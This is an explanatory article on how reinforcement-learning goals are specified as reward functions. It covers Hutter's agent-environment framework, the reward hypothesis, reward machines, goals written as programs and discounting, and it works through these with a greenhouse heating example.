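# Defining a goal as a reward function over observations in a noisy, uncertain environment

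## Agents, environments and goals in one framework

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn from its own actions and their results to achieve a goal. The agent may be a chess program, a robot or any other system that takes in information and chooses actions. A designer usually states the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of the agent's activity. The agent's task is to maximize the total of those numbers.

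Defining a goal as a reward function is fairly simple when the agent sees everything that matters and its actions always have the same effect. Most agents, however, receive incomplete and sometimes wrong observations, such as camera frames or instrument readings. The same action may succeed one time and fail the next, and the agent often does not know how its environment works. The designer then has to decide what the rewards depend on, how they combine into a total, and what it means to maximize that total when it depends partly on chance.

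### Where the framework comes from

In 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* described a version of the framework that makes very few assumptions about the world. The agent works in cycles. In each one, it produces an output and the environment responds with an input. Each input has a regular part, which carries information, and a "credit", a number that serves as feedback. The agent's utility is the sum of its credits. In Hutter's chess example, each cycle is one move, and the agent receives a credit of 1 only at the end of a game it has won. An agent that maximised only the next credit would play very badly, so the sum has to run over the whole future.

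Hutter also explained that he placed the credit among the inputs because humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". His shorter paper from December of the same year, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), calls the credit a "reward", the usual word in reinforcement learning. Hutter claimed no novelty for this part of the theory, which he regarded as the essence of sequential decision theory. His addition was an agent that does not know its environment in advance, which the later literature calls AIXI.

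In 2004 Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, made a much broader claim, now called the reward hypothesis. He held that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, a number that the agent receives repeatedly. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) give two sources for the wording, a page on Sutton's website and a 2017 lecture by Michael Littman. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits both men.

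"Scalar" means the signal is a single number, so a designer who cares about several things must first decide how to trade them off. "Cumulative sum" means later rewards count as well as the next one. "Expected value" is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Reward in this sense is different from pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later achievement.

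The reward hypothesis remains in dispute. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as one of three assumptions the field should relax. Researchers can still use the framework without accepting the hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, keep Hutter's cycle of outputs and inputs but let the designer replace the sum of rewards with another function of the agent's experience.

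### Actions, percepts and histories

A small greenhouse illustrates the definitions. Each morning an agent either heats a seed bed or waits, and then reads a thermometer that shows "warm" or "cold". The bed is warm with probability 0.8 if the agent heats it and 0.3 if it waits. The thermometer is right 90% of the time, whether the bed is warm or cold. Heat does not carry over from one day to the next.

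At step t, the agent takes an action, aₜ, and then receives an observation, oₜ, from the environment. The percept, eₜ, is everything the agent receives at that step. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the percept as an observation together with a numerical reward, while Wyeth and Hutter treat the reward as optional. In the greenhouse, the agent receives no reward from outside, so the percept is just the thermometer reading.

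A history, h, is the sequence of actions and percepts so far:

hₜ = a₁e₁a₂e₂ … aₜeₜ

Three days in the greenhouse might produce the history heat, "warm", wait, "cold", heat, "warm". The history starts with an action, as in Hutter and Leike. Bowling and colleagues start with an observation, which shifts the indices but changes little else.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after each history. It takes the whole history as input because, in general, no shorter summary preserves everything relevant to the next choice. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept after each history and action. Here μ denotes the true environment and ν a hypothesis about it.

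The environment covers everything between the agent's action and the agent's next percept, and this includes the instruments. In the greenhouse a "warm" reading can come about in two ways. Either the bed is warm and the thermometer is right, or the bed is cold and the thermometer is wrong. Adding the two gives the environment's rule for each action:

μ("warm" | heat) = 0.8×0.9 + 0.2×0.1 = 0.74

μ("warm" | wait) = 0.3×0.9 + 0.7×0.1 = 0.34

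The condition of the bed, a hidden state that the agent can only infer, no longer appears in these two lines. A better thermometer would change the environment in the mathematical sense, even though the greenhouse stayed the same. If the thermometer were right 99% of the time, for instance, the first figure would be 0.794. Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about a monochrome and a colour camera in front of the same scene.

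The framework separates the agent from its environment. The agent affects the environment only through actions, and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and concedes that it is often false. It fits a program that plays chess or Go, but not a robot, because the robot's computer is physically part of the environment the robot acts on.

### The probability of a history

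An environment on its own does not give the probability of a history, because it contains no information about which actions the agent will choose. A policy on its own does not do so either. Together they do, by multiplication:

P(hₜ | π, μ) = π(a₁) × μ(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | h₁) × μ(e₂ | h₁a₂) × … × π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) × μ(eₜ | hₜ₋₁aₜ)

The factors alternate between policy terms and environment terms, just as the interaction alternates between actions and percepts. Each policy term is the probability that the agent takes the next action given everything so far, and each environment term is the probability of the percept that follows. No environment term depends on future actions.

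Suppose the greenhouse agent heats on the first day and after every "cold" reading, and tosses a fair coin after a "warm" reading to decide whether to heat or wait. The history heat, "warm", wait, "cold", heat, "warm" then has policy terms of 1, 0.5 and 1. Its environment terms are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.74, where 0.66 is the chance of a "cold" reading after waiting. The product of all six terms is about 0.18. An agent that heated every day could not produce this history, because its policy term for "wait" is 0.

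### Chance and ignorance

An agent may be unable to predict its next percept because the environment is stochastic or because the agent is uncertain about it. In a stochastic environment, the next percept is a matter of chance even for someone who knows the environment's rule completely. An uncertain agent does not know which rule is the true one. Van Roy calls unpredictability from chance aleatoric and unpredictability from ignorance epistemic. He adds a third kind, algorithmic, which arises when the agent chooses its own actions at random, like the coin-tossing agent above.

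Noise and uncertainty can each occur without the other. The greenhouse is stochastic, but an agent that knows the figures 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 is not uncertain about the environment, so more experience would not improve its forecasts. Suppose instead that a greenhouse has a perfect heater, a perfect thermometer and two switches, only one of which works. Nothing in it happens by chance, but an agent that does not know which switch works cannot predict the first reading. Most practical cases combine the two. If the heater's quality is unknown, the agent does not know how often the heater will work, and even after learning the rate, it cannot be sure whether the heater will work on a given day.

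The distinction matters because experience affects the two differently. Leike observes that in a deterministic environment, one unexpected percept refutes a hypothesis outright, so the agent with two switches needs only one morning to find out which hypothesis is correct. In a stochastic environment, an improbable percept only makes the hypothesis less credible. A "cold" reading after heating doesn't prove that the heater is broken, because a working heater still leads to that reading on 26% of days.

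The source of a probability, however, makes no difference when computing an average. Hutter pointed out that his μ has two interpretations. The environment may really behave by chance, or it may be deterministic, with the probabilities reflecting only incomplete knowledge of which deterministic environment is the true one. He remarked that the interpretation does not affect the mathematics that follows. The 0.8 in the greenhouse could describe an erratic heater, or a reliable one whose success depends on a draught that the agent cannot detect. If the draught changes independently from day to day, the agent will never be able to tell which account is true.

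Where to draw the line is therefore partly a modelling decision. Van Roy shows this with coins of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the outset. One model treats the bias as an unknown feature of the environment and the toss as chance. Another has no unknown feature at all. Its rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

so that after two heads and one tail the figure is 3/5. The rule is completely definite, and all the unpredictability now counts as chance. Both models give the agent the same probability for every next observation. The second one has absorbed the learning into the environment's rule, which now depends on the history where the original rule depended only on the coin. An argument about whether some piece of doubt is "really" chance or ignorance may thus have no answer until somebody specifies the model.

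### Reward, return and value

A reward function, r, assigns a number to each step. For the greenhouse, let

r = 1 if the reading is "warm", and r = 0 if it is "cold"

This reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step. A bonus for three "warm" readings in a row would not be Markov, because the latest reading does not show whether the previous two were also "warm".

The return is the total of the rewards along one history. In many applications the designer multiplies each reward by a discount, a weight γₜ that makes later rewards count for less:

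return = γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

If the interaction never ends, the unweighted sum of rewards may grow without limit, so Leike requires discount weights with a finite sum. Over a fixed number of days in the greenhouse, every weight can equal 1. The history heat, "warm", wait, "cold", heat, "warm" then has a return of 2.

A utility function, u, is more general. It assigns a number to a whole history in any way the designer likes, and the return is a special case. The value of a policy is its expected utility. To find it over a given number of steps, one lists every history of that length, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds the results:

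V(π, μ) = sum over all histories h of P(h | π, μ) × u(h)

The same formula works with a hypothesis ν, or an average of several hypotheses, in place of μ. An agent that does not know the true environment has to use one of these substitutes, so the value it calculates may differ from its policy's true value.

In the greenhouse, heating yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.74 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.74 a day, compared with 0.34 for waiting. Because each day starts afresh, heating today does not reduce tomorrow's expected reward, and the best policy is to heat every morning. The 0.74 is the chance of a "warm" reading after heating, which is lower than the 0.8 chance that the bed is warm.

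In other environments, an action also affects whether the agent can receive later rewards. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, with discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each time the agent takes action 2, however, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives that step's reward. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always takes action 2, its chance of surviving to receive each reward halves with every step, so the value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. Always taking action 2 is therefore the worse policy despite its larger reward, which could not be determined from the reward function alone.

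### A fixed function and a random history

The numbers 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 are part of the greenhouse environment, not its reward function. A new heater or a better thermometer would change the value of every policy and might change which policy is best, but a "warm" reading would still earn 1 and a "cold" one 0. Bowling and colleagues make the same separation by defining goals as preferences among histories, or among probability distributions over histories, without reference to an environment. The environment then limits which histories can occur and how likely they are.

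Chance enters through the history. With a stochastic environment the agent cannot determine in advance which history it will get, even if it knows the rule perfectly and follows the best policy. The reward function assigns definite numbers to whichever history occurs. Over three days, the two simplest policies in the greenhouse lead to these probabilities:

| "Warm" readings in three days | Heating every day | Waiting every day |
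|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.427 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.039 |
| Expected return | 2.22 | 1.02 |

Heating is clearly the better policy by expected return, a standard that rests on axioms about rational preference, but it is not certain to produce the better result. If two agents tended separate greenhouses for three days, one heating every morning and the other always waiting, the agent that waited would finish with more "warm" readings about 7% of the time. In roughly one of every 57 such runs, the agent that heated would get three "cold" readings and receive no reward, even though it had followed the best policy. The reward function defines the goal exactly, but a policy can only make achieving it probable.

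## Choosing what the reward function reads

The designer of a reward function has to decide what information it uses. The greenhouse reward uses only the latest thermometer reading, which is enough if the goal is to have as many "warm" mornings as possible. But many goals depend on a sequence of events. Suppose the seeds need a spell of warmth to germinate, so the gardener wants to give a reward of 1 the first time the thermometer reads "warm" on three consecutive mornings. Like the earlier bonus for three "warm" readings in a row, this reward is not Markov.

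The designer has four main options. The environment can deliver the reward as a number inside the percept, or the function can compute it from the latest action and observation. The designer can also assign a utility to the whole history, or combine the latest step with a small memory of earlier events. The choice affects which goals the designer can express and how much the agent or the designer has to remember.

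### A number inside the percept

In Hutter's framework, the reward arrives with the observation, so the agent's reward function only has to copy a number. This suits goals a person can recognize but cannot write down as a rule. A gardener who inspects the seedlings at noon can score them from 0 to 10 without being able to define a healthy seedling. The gardener may also notice things the agent has no instrument to detect.

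Bowling and colleagues point out that the word "received" in the reward hypothesis covers two situations. They call a goal subjective if the reward is in the agent's observation or the agent can compute it from that observation. They call a goal objective if an outside observer, usually the designer, supplies the reward as an additional signal. The terms refer only to whose observations determine the reward, so a subjective goal need not be a matter of taste. A reward of 1 for each "warm" reading defines a subjective goal because the agent can compute it. The gardener's noon score defines an objective goal because the gardener supplies it.

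For objective goals, Bowling and colleagues give the designer a separate stream of observations and define preferences over the designer's histories instead of the agent's. The designer may see everything the agent sees and more, including the agent's actions. This covers several common ways of teaching an agent, such as demonstrating the desired behaviour or ranking examples of it. A reward that follows a simple rule based on the designer's observations can therefore look erratic to an agent that sees less. For example, the agent might heat the bed and read "warm" on two mornings but score 8 on one and only 3 on the other, because the gardener found mould that day.

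The main drawback of a delivered reward is that the agent cannot see the rule behind it and has to discover by trial and error what earns a reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, argue that this is often unnecessary. In most applications, including those where the agent acts in the real world, somebody has to program the reward function, and that person could show the agent the code. Their argument is weaker for the gardener, who has no code to show.

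The channel that carries the reward can also be faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) cites a proof that learning is impossible if the rewards can be corrupted arbitrarily. An agent therefore needs some assumption about the errors to learn from the rewards it receives.

### The latest action and observation

A Markov reward uses only the latest step. The greenhouse has two actions and two readings, so the designer chooses only four numbers and can check each one. Including the action lets the designer penalize effort. If a "warm" reading adds 1 to the reward and heating subtracts 0.2, the expected daily reward is 0.74 − 0.2 = 0.54 for heating and 0.34 for waiting. Heating is better as long as its penalty is less than 0.40, the difference between 0.74 and 0.34.

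The individual numbers have meaning only through the comparison they produce. Over a fixed number of days, rewards of 10 for "warm" and 3 for "cold" rank the greenhouse policies in the same order as rewards of 1 and 0. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language, and the preferences those rewards express to its meaning. They attribute much of the popularity of Markov rewards to ease of calculation. Such rewards work well with dynamic programming, which breaks a long decision problem into single steps and finds the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.

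A reward function that reads only the latest step cannot depend on anything that step leaves out. Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, even when the agent observes the full state of its environment. Partial observations restrict the reward further, because two situations that call for different rewards may look identical to the agent.

### A utility for the whole history

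Assigning a utility to the whole history removes the restriction. For the gardener's new goal, let

u(h) = 1 if h contains three "warm" readings in a row, and u(h) = 0 otherwise

The designer could equally well use the longest run of "warm" readings or subtract a penalty for heating on two consecutive days.

A utility of this kind seems to abandon the idea of a reward for each step, but Bowling and colleagues give a simple way to recover it. After each step, the agent receives the change in utility which that step has caused:

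r = u(h followed by the new step) − u(h)

Suppose the readings over five days are "cold", "warm", "warm", "warm", "cold". The utility after each day is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The agent receives a reward once, on the morning of the third consecutive "warm" reading.

The method works for any utility function because the intermediate terms cancel. If h₀ is the empty history and hₙ is the history after n steps, the total reward is

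[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀)

If the empty history has a utility of 0, the stepwise rewards add up to the utility of the final history. This holds for every history, so it also holds for the average over histories, and each policy has the same value under the stepwise rewards as under the original utility. The rewards have to be added without a discount, because discounting would prevent the terms from cancelling.

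The formula also requires a utility for unfinished histories. If the designer cares only about how things stand after ten days, they can assign every shorter history a utility of 0, and the agent then gets its entire reward on the tenth day. Assigning sensible utilities to shorter histories gives the agent earlier feedback without changing the total reward over the ten days.

According to Bowling and colleagues, with this method the reward hypothesis follows directly from the standard axioms of rational preference, which guarantee that a suitable utility function exists. They find this answer unsatisfying because the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it. The amount of memory needed depends on the utility function. To reward a new longest run, the agent must know the length of the current run and the longest one so far. Much more memory is needed if a designer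 assigns an unrelated number to each ten-day history. Each day has two possible actions and two possible readings, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories. Calculating the last reward requires knowing which of the 4⁹ = 262,144 nine-day histories came before it. Over 30 days there are about 10¹⁸ histories. In general the calculation requires complete memory, and Bowling and colleagues conclude that an agent or outside observer with limited resources may be unable to perform it.

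### The latest step and a small memory

Most practical goals do not need a complete record. Statisticians call a summary sufficient for some purpose if it gives the same answer as the full data. *Descriptive History Representations* (Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents, for instance by condensing a customer's past interactions with a recommendation system into a short written profile. For the goal of three "warm" mornings, a sufficient summary is the length of the current run and whether the agent has already received the reward.

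A reward machine is a way of writing down such a memory together with the payments that depend on it. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed it in 2018 and gave a fuller account in their 2020 paper. The machine has a finite number of memory states, one of which is the starting state. At each step it takes in an event, pays a reward and moves to its next state, and fixed rules determine both the payment and the move. A labelling function translates the agent's raw experience into events. In the greenhouse the events are simply the readings "warm" and "cold", and a machine for the gardener's goal looks like this:

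| Memory state | If the reading is "warm" | If the reading is "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| A: no current run (start) | Pay 0, go to B | Pay 0, stay in A |
| B: one "warm" reading in a row | Pay 0, go to C | Pay 0, go to A |
| C: two "warm" readings in a row | Pay 1, go to D | Pay 0, go to A |
| D: reward already paid | Pay 0, stay in D | Pay 0, stay in D |

If the readings are "warm", "warm", "cold", "warm", "warm", "warm", the machine moves through B, C, A, B and C to D and gives a reward of 1 on the sixth morning. Its four memory states replace more than a million ten-day histories. No smaller machine would work. The agent needs three more "warm" readings from A to receive the reward, two from B and one from C, and it cannot receive any reward from D, so merging any two states would produce a wrong reward on some future morning.

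The memory also makes a policy's value easier to calculate. An agent that heats every day gets its reward within the first three days with probability 0.74³ ≈ 0.405. For ten days, we can start with a probability of 1 for state A and update the probabilities of the four states once per day, without listing the histories. The same agent has reached D after ten days with a probability of about 0.905.

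Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the reward becomes Markov again if the memory state counts as part of the situation. The reward then depends only on the latest step of the environment and the machine combined, rather than on the environment's history, so ordinary learning methods apply. An agent with access to the machine can also learn more from each experience, because it can work out what reward the same event would have produced in every other memory state. In one of their examples, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine specifies the task's two stages, which the robot would otherwise have to infer from a reward that arrives only at the end.

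A machine with a single memory state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can express any goal that depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetitions. A finite machine cannot express goals that require counting without an upper limit. For example, if the greenhouse operates forever, no finite machine can give a reward of 1 for every new longest run of "warm" readings, because the length of the longest run may exceed any fixed number of memory states. If the number of days is fixed, a large enough machine can always express the goal, but in the worst case it is little more than a list of all the histories.

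Calculating the reward can take more or less memory than acting well. In the greenhouse it takes more, because heating every morning is the best way to get three "warm" readings in a row, so the agent can ignore the memory state when it chooses an action. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes a task where it takes less. An agent has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. It observes only which area it is in. The smallest correct reward machine has two memory states, for before and after the visit to the toilet, because the reward depends on no other past event. But an agent with only that memory has no record of whether it has the key, so it cannot predict whether the locked door will open. The paper therefore adds a second automaton,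 a transition machine, which stores whatever is needed to predict the next observation.

### Inferring a machine from data

Sometimes nobody can write the reward machine in advance, for example because the rewards come from a person or an unfamiliar system. Some methods instead search for the smallest machine consistent with the agent's recorded histories. Most of these methods assume clean data, but the recorded rewards or events can contain errors.

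Corazza and colleagues deal with errors in the rewards in a paper they presented in 2022 and extended in 2025. In their example, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum and delivers the ore to a market, where the price depends partly on chance. The same sequence of events may earn 0.95 on one trip and 1 on the next. No ordinary reward machine can produce both numbers from one sequence, so a search for a machine that fits the data exactly finds none. If the recorded sequences all differ slightly, the search may succeed by adding more and more memory states that merely reproduce the random variation.

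Their solution is a stochastic reward machine, in which each transition gives a reward drawn from a probability distribution. They prove that two such machines lead to the same best policy if their average rewards agree after every sequence of events, so the search only has to recover the averages. The method needs a known limit on the size of the noise, and it accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within that limit of the predicted average. It also assumes that noise does not hide the difference between two rewards. A reward spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 and one spread evenly between 0 and 1 violate this assumption, because the wider range covers the narrower one even though their averages are 0.15 and 0.5. In two case studies, the method substantially outperformed methods that ignore noise, and it also outperformed a simple attempt to average the noise away.

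Errors in the events are closer to the greenhouse problem. The machine above has no such errors because its goal is about the readings themselves. If the goal were for the bed to be warm on three mornings, a faulty thermometer could move the machine into the wrong state. After three days of heating and three "warm" readings, the chance that the bed was warm every time is only about 92%.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method for this situation. Prob-IRM uses the sensor outputs to calculate a probability for each event, then searches for a machine. The search penalises both complexity and each recorded history that the machine fails to explain, and it favours explaining the histories whose events are least in doubt. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each memory state because it cannot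 be sure which one is correct. Prob-IRM looks for a new machine when a history probably contradicts the current one.

In tests at various noise levels, agents using Prob-IRM did about as well as agents given hand-written machines, and better than agents that tracked the past with a recurrent neural network, a general-purpose form of learned memory. The result is encouraging for goals with a clear sequence of stages, but the agent gets considerable help. It starts with a list of relevant events and sensors for detecting them, and the environment indicates whether each finished attempt succeeded or failed.

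*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a reward machine from the behaviour of an agent already pursuing the goal, without using the list of events or the rewards. If the agent chooses its actions with different probabilities on two visits to the same place, the difference must come from its memory, so the two histories must have led to different memory states. Each such pair of histories gives a constraint, and a computer searches for a machine and event labels that satisfy all the constraints.

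Shehab and colleagues prove that histories up to a certain length contain all the constraints that matter. That length is the number of environment states multiplied by the square of the largest number of memory states the machine might have. For a grid of 25 squares and at most four memory states, it is 25 × 4² = 400 steps. They reduce the data required by requesting longer histories only when needed, and demonstrate the method on several small grid worlds. The method requires a model of the environment and the agent's action probabilities, which an observer would normally have to estimate.

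Even with perfect data, behaviour may not reveal the exact goal, because several machines can lead to the same best policy. Shehab and colleagues claim only to recover a machine that is equivalent to the true one in this sense. An observer who saw the greenhouse agent heat every morning could not tell whether it was rewarded for three "warm" readings in a row or for each one separately. Their method can reveal somewhat more than this example suggests because it assumes an agent that also gets a bonus for varying its actions. Such an agent varies them more when its choice of action affects the reward less, and after reaching state D it would have no reason to prefer heating.

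Wu and colleagues' approach is much faster than earlier ones, up to about a thousand times faster in their experiments. But it applies only to environments where the same action in the same hidden state always has the same effect and each hidden state always produces the same observation, and the greenhouse meets neither condition. Other methods now handle noisy rewards, noisy events, missing rewards and partial observation, but each was designed for a particular gap in the data. A designer who knows the rule would do better to write the machine directly.

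### Goals as programs

A designer can also write the reward function as a program, which is often easier to read than a table of memory states. A few lines of code with two counters can reward each new longest run of "warm" readings, a goal that no finite machine can express over an unlimited period. In their comparison of goal languages, Abel and Ho say that reward machines can express more than Markov rewards because the machines can describe patterns over time, and that programs have the further advantage of combining simpler goals into complex ones.

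Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, tested how well programs capture goals that people invent for themselves. They asked participants to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and make up a single-player game. The researchers collected 98 usable games, such as throwing balls into a bin or stacking blocks, and translated each by hand into a small programming language. Every program has a section that describes the relevant behaviour and another that converts it into a score. A program may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

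Five structures, including those for throwing a ball into a bin, made up almost half of all the structures in the game programs, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. A language with reusable parts could express many of the participants' ideas that a fixed list of goals would have missed.

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, explains how a program produces a reward. An interpreter converts the program into a state machine modelled on the reward machine, goes through a record of the player's actions and the state of the room, and calculates the score. The researchers left out a few rare and complicated conditions. In those cases, they would rather the interpreter miss an event that occurred than count one that did not.

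The evidence mostly concerns goals that were easy to score. The instructions required every game to have a scoring system, and the researchers excluded games that were unclear or needed too much interpretation. Davidson and colleagues reply that any goal can be scored by giving a reward when it is achieved, but that still requires a test for whether it has been achieved. They acknowledge that it is not obvious how to write a program for an abstract goal such as "I want to do well in school", and that two people may understand the same description differently. They suggest that several programs, each with a probability, could represent such a goal.

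Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, are more critical of reducing every goal to a reward function. They consider this approach simple but insufficient, both for people who specify goals for machines and for agents that set their own goals in order to learn.

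## Choosing how rewards add up over time

After defining the reward for each step, the designer has to choose how the rewards combine. A gardener who gives a reward of 1 for three "warm" readings in a row may want those readings as early as possible, by the tenth day, or at any time. The reward function can be the same in all three cases, with only the rule for adding up rewards changing.

### Four ways to add up rewards

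| Rule | Formula | When it is finite, if rewards stay within fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Finite total | r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ | Always |
| Discounted sum | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | If γ is at least 0 and less than 1 |
| Average per step | Limit of (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows | Whenever the limit exists |
| Step-varying discount | γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + … | If the weights have a finite sum |

A finite undiscounted total requires a known number of steps, m. If the interaction has no fixed end, a constant discount keeps the sum finite, because rewards of at most 1 can add up to no more than 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that limit is 10, the same as for ten undiscounted days. Heating the greenhouse every morning forever then has a value of 7.4, and waiting has a value of 3.4. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions that a constant discount can represent either a fixed interest rate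 or a chance of 1 − γ at each step that the agent dies and does not care about what follows.

The average reward per step is 0.74 for heating and 0.34 for waiting. A long-run average cannot be infinite if the rewards have fixed limits, but it may not exist. For example, if the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, the running average keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3. Early rewards have no effect on a long-run average, so an agent could wait for a thousand mornings before it started heating and still average 0.74.

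Bowling and colleagues compare running totals instead. They rank one policy at least as high as another if its expected total is at least as large from some step onwards. A policy with a higher average always ranks higher, and policies with equal averages can sometimes be ranked too. If one agent heats every morning and another waits only on the first morning, their averages are equal, but the second agent's expected total stays 0.40 lower forever. This method can't rank two policies whose expected totals keep overtaking each other.

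Weights that vary with the step need more care because their sum can be infinite. Economists often describe human impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where a smaller κ means a more farsighted agent. With κ = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first million add up to only about 14.4, but the sum has no upper limit. Lattimore and Hutter raise each denominator to a power slightly greater than 1, which makes the sum finite and barely changes the weights at short delays.

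The discount can also depend on what happens. Bowling and colleagues derive such a discount from an axiom about preferences, and their formula multiplies each reward by the discounts of all the steps before it. This gives an ordinary total if every discount is 1, and the usual discounted sum if every discount is the same number below 1. A discount of 0 after a certain event cancels all later rewards, so it marks the end of an episode, a self-contained run such as one game of chess.

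### The discount is part of the goal

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 at step ten, nine steps later. The later reward is worth 3γ⁹ now:

γ = 0.9: 3 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 1.16

γ = 0.8: 3 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.40

At γ = 0.9 the agent should wait for the reward of 3, and at γ = 0.8 it should take the reward of 1 immediately. The options are equally good at γ ≈ 0.885. Only the discount differs between these cases, so a designer who lowers it to make learning easier may have changed the goal. An undiscounted total favours the 3 however late it comes. A long-run average gives no reason to prefer either, because a single reward does not affect it.

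The meaning of a discount also depends on the length of a step. If the greenhouse agent starts acting twice a day, a discount of 0.9 per step amounts to 0.81 per day. To keep the original goal, the designer has to use √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per half-day.

### Keeping to a plan

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + κt, can reproduce this reversal. With κ = 1, the $100 is initially worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44. Thirty days later, they are worth 100 and 55. A constant discount factor γ cannot produce a reversal. At γ = 0.9, the two sums are worth 100 and 99 on the thirtieth day, and thirty days earlier both are smaller by the same factor, 0.9³⁰, so the $100 is worth more on both dates.

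Lattimore and Hutter call a discount scheme time-consistent if an agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans in every environment. They let the agent use a new list of weights at each step, and prove that the scheme is consistent exactly when every new list is a constant multiple of the original one over the remaining steps. One direction holds because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the agent's ranking of plans unchanged. To prove the converse, they consider a choice between one reward at an earlier step and another at a later step. The ratio of the two weights determines how large the later reward must be for the agent to prefer it. If that ratio changed over time, some pair of rewards would make the agent abandon its plan.

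Usually the weights depend only on the delay, so the agent restarts the same list of weights at each step. Consistency then requires a constant discount, meaning that each weight is the same fraction of the one before it. Robert Strotz reached this conclusion in 1955. A fixed lifetime, with a weight of 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, is also consistent because the final date does not move. A rolling horizon, in which the agent always counts only the next few steps, is inconsistent.

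Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly a rolling horizon can work. The agent can collect a growing reward at any step: 1/2 at the first, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one decides at the first step to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it can get 3/4 at the third, so it waits again. It delays forever and receives nothing. With a constant discount of 0.9, the first four options are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 when viewed from the first step, and the agent collects its reward at the third step as planned.

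Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is also a rolling horizon. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that serious problems are rare there because few games have rewards like those in their example. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in a constant discount, cause only small losses. An agent that knows its weights will change may benefit from giving up some reward to commit itself in advance.

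Bowling and colleagues describe a similar requirement for goals that need not involve rewards. A preference between two continuations of a history should be the same whether that history is still a possibility or has already happened.

### Changes that leave the goal alone

Different reward functions can define the same goal because rewards matter only through the comparisons they produce. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies the value of every policy by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Bowling and colleagues prove that this is the only change possible to a Markov reward that must represent given preferences among histories of every length. More changes are possible if the designer compares only complete histories.

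Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because every total changes by the same amount. If episodes vary in length, it can reverse the goal. Suppose an agent receives −1 at each step until it finishes a task. Finishing in 5 steps gives −5 and finishing in 10 gives −10, so the agent does better by finishing sooner. If the designer adds 2 to each reward to avoid negative numbers, the totals become +5 and +10, and the agent now does best by taking as long as possible.

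The error disappears if the agent also receives the added 2 after it has finished. Over ten steps, the faster agent then gets 5 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 15 and the slower one gets 10, which restores the original difference of 5. If the interaction never ends, an added constant c raises every discounted sum by c/(1 − γ) and every average by c, so the ranking stays the same.

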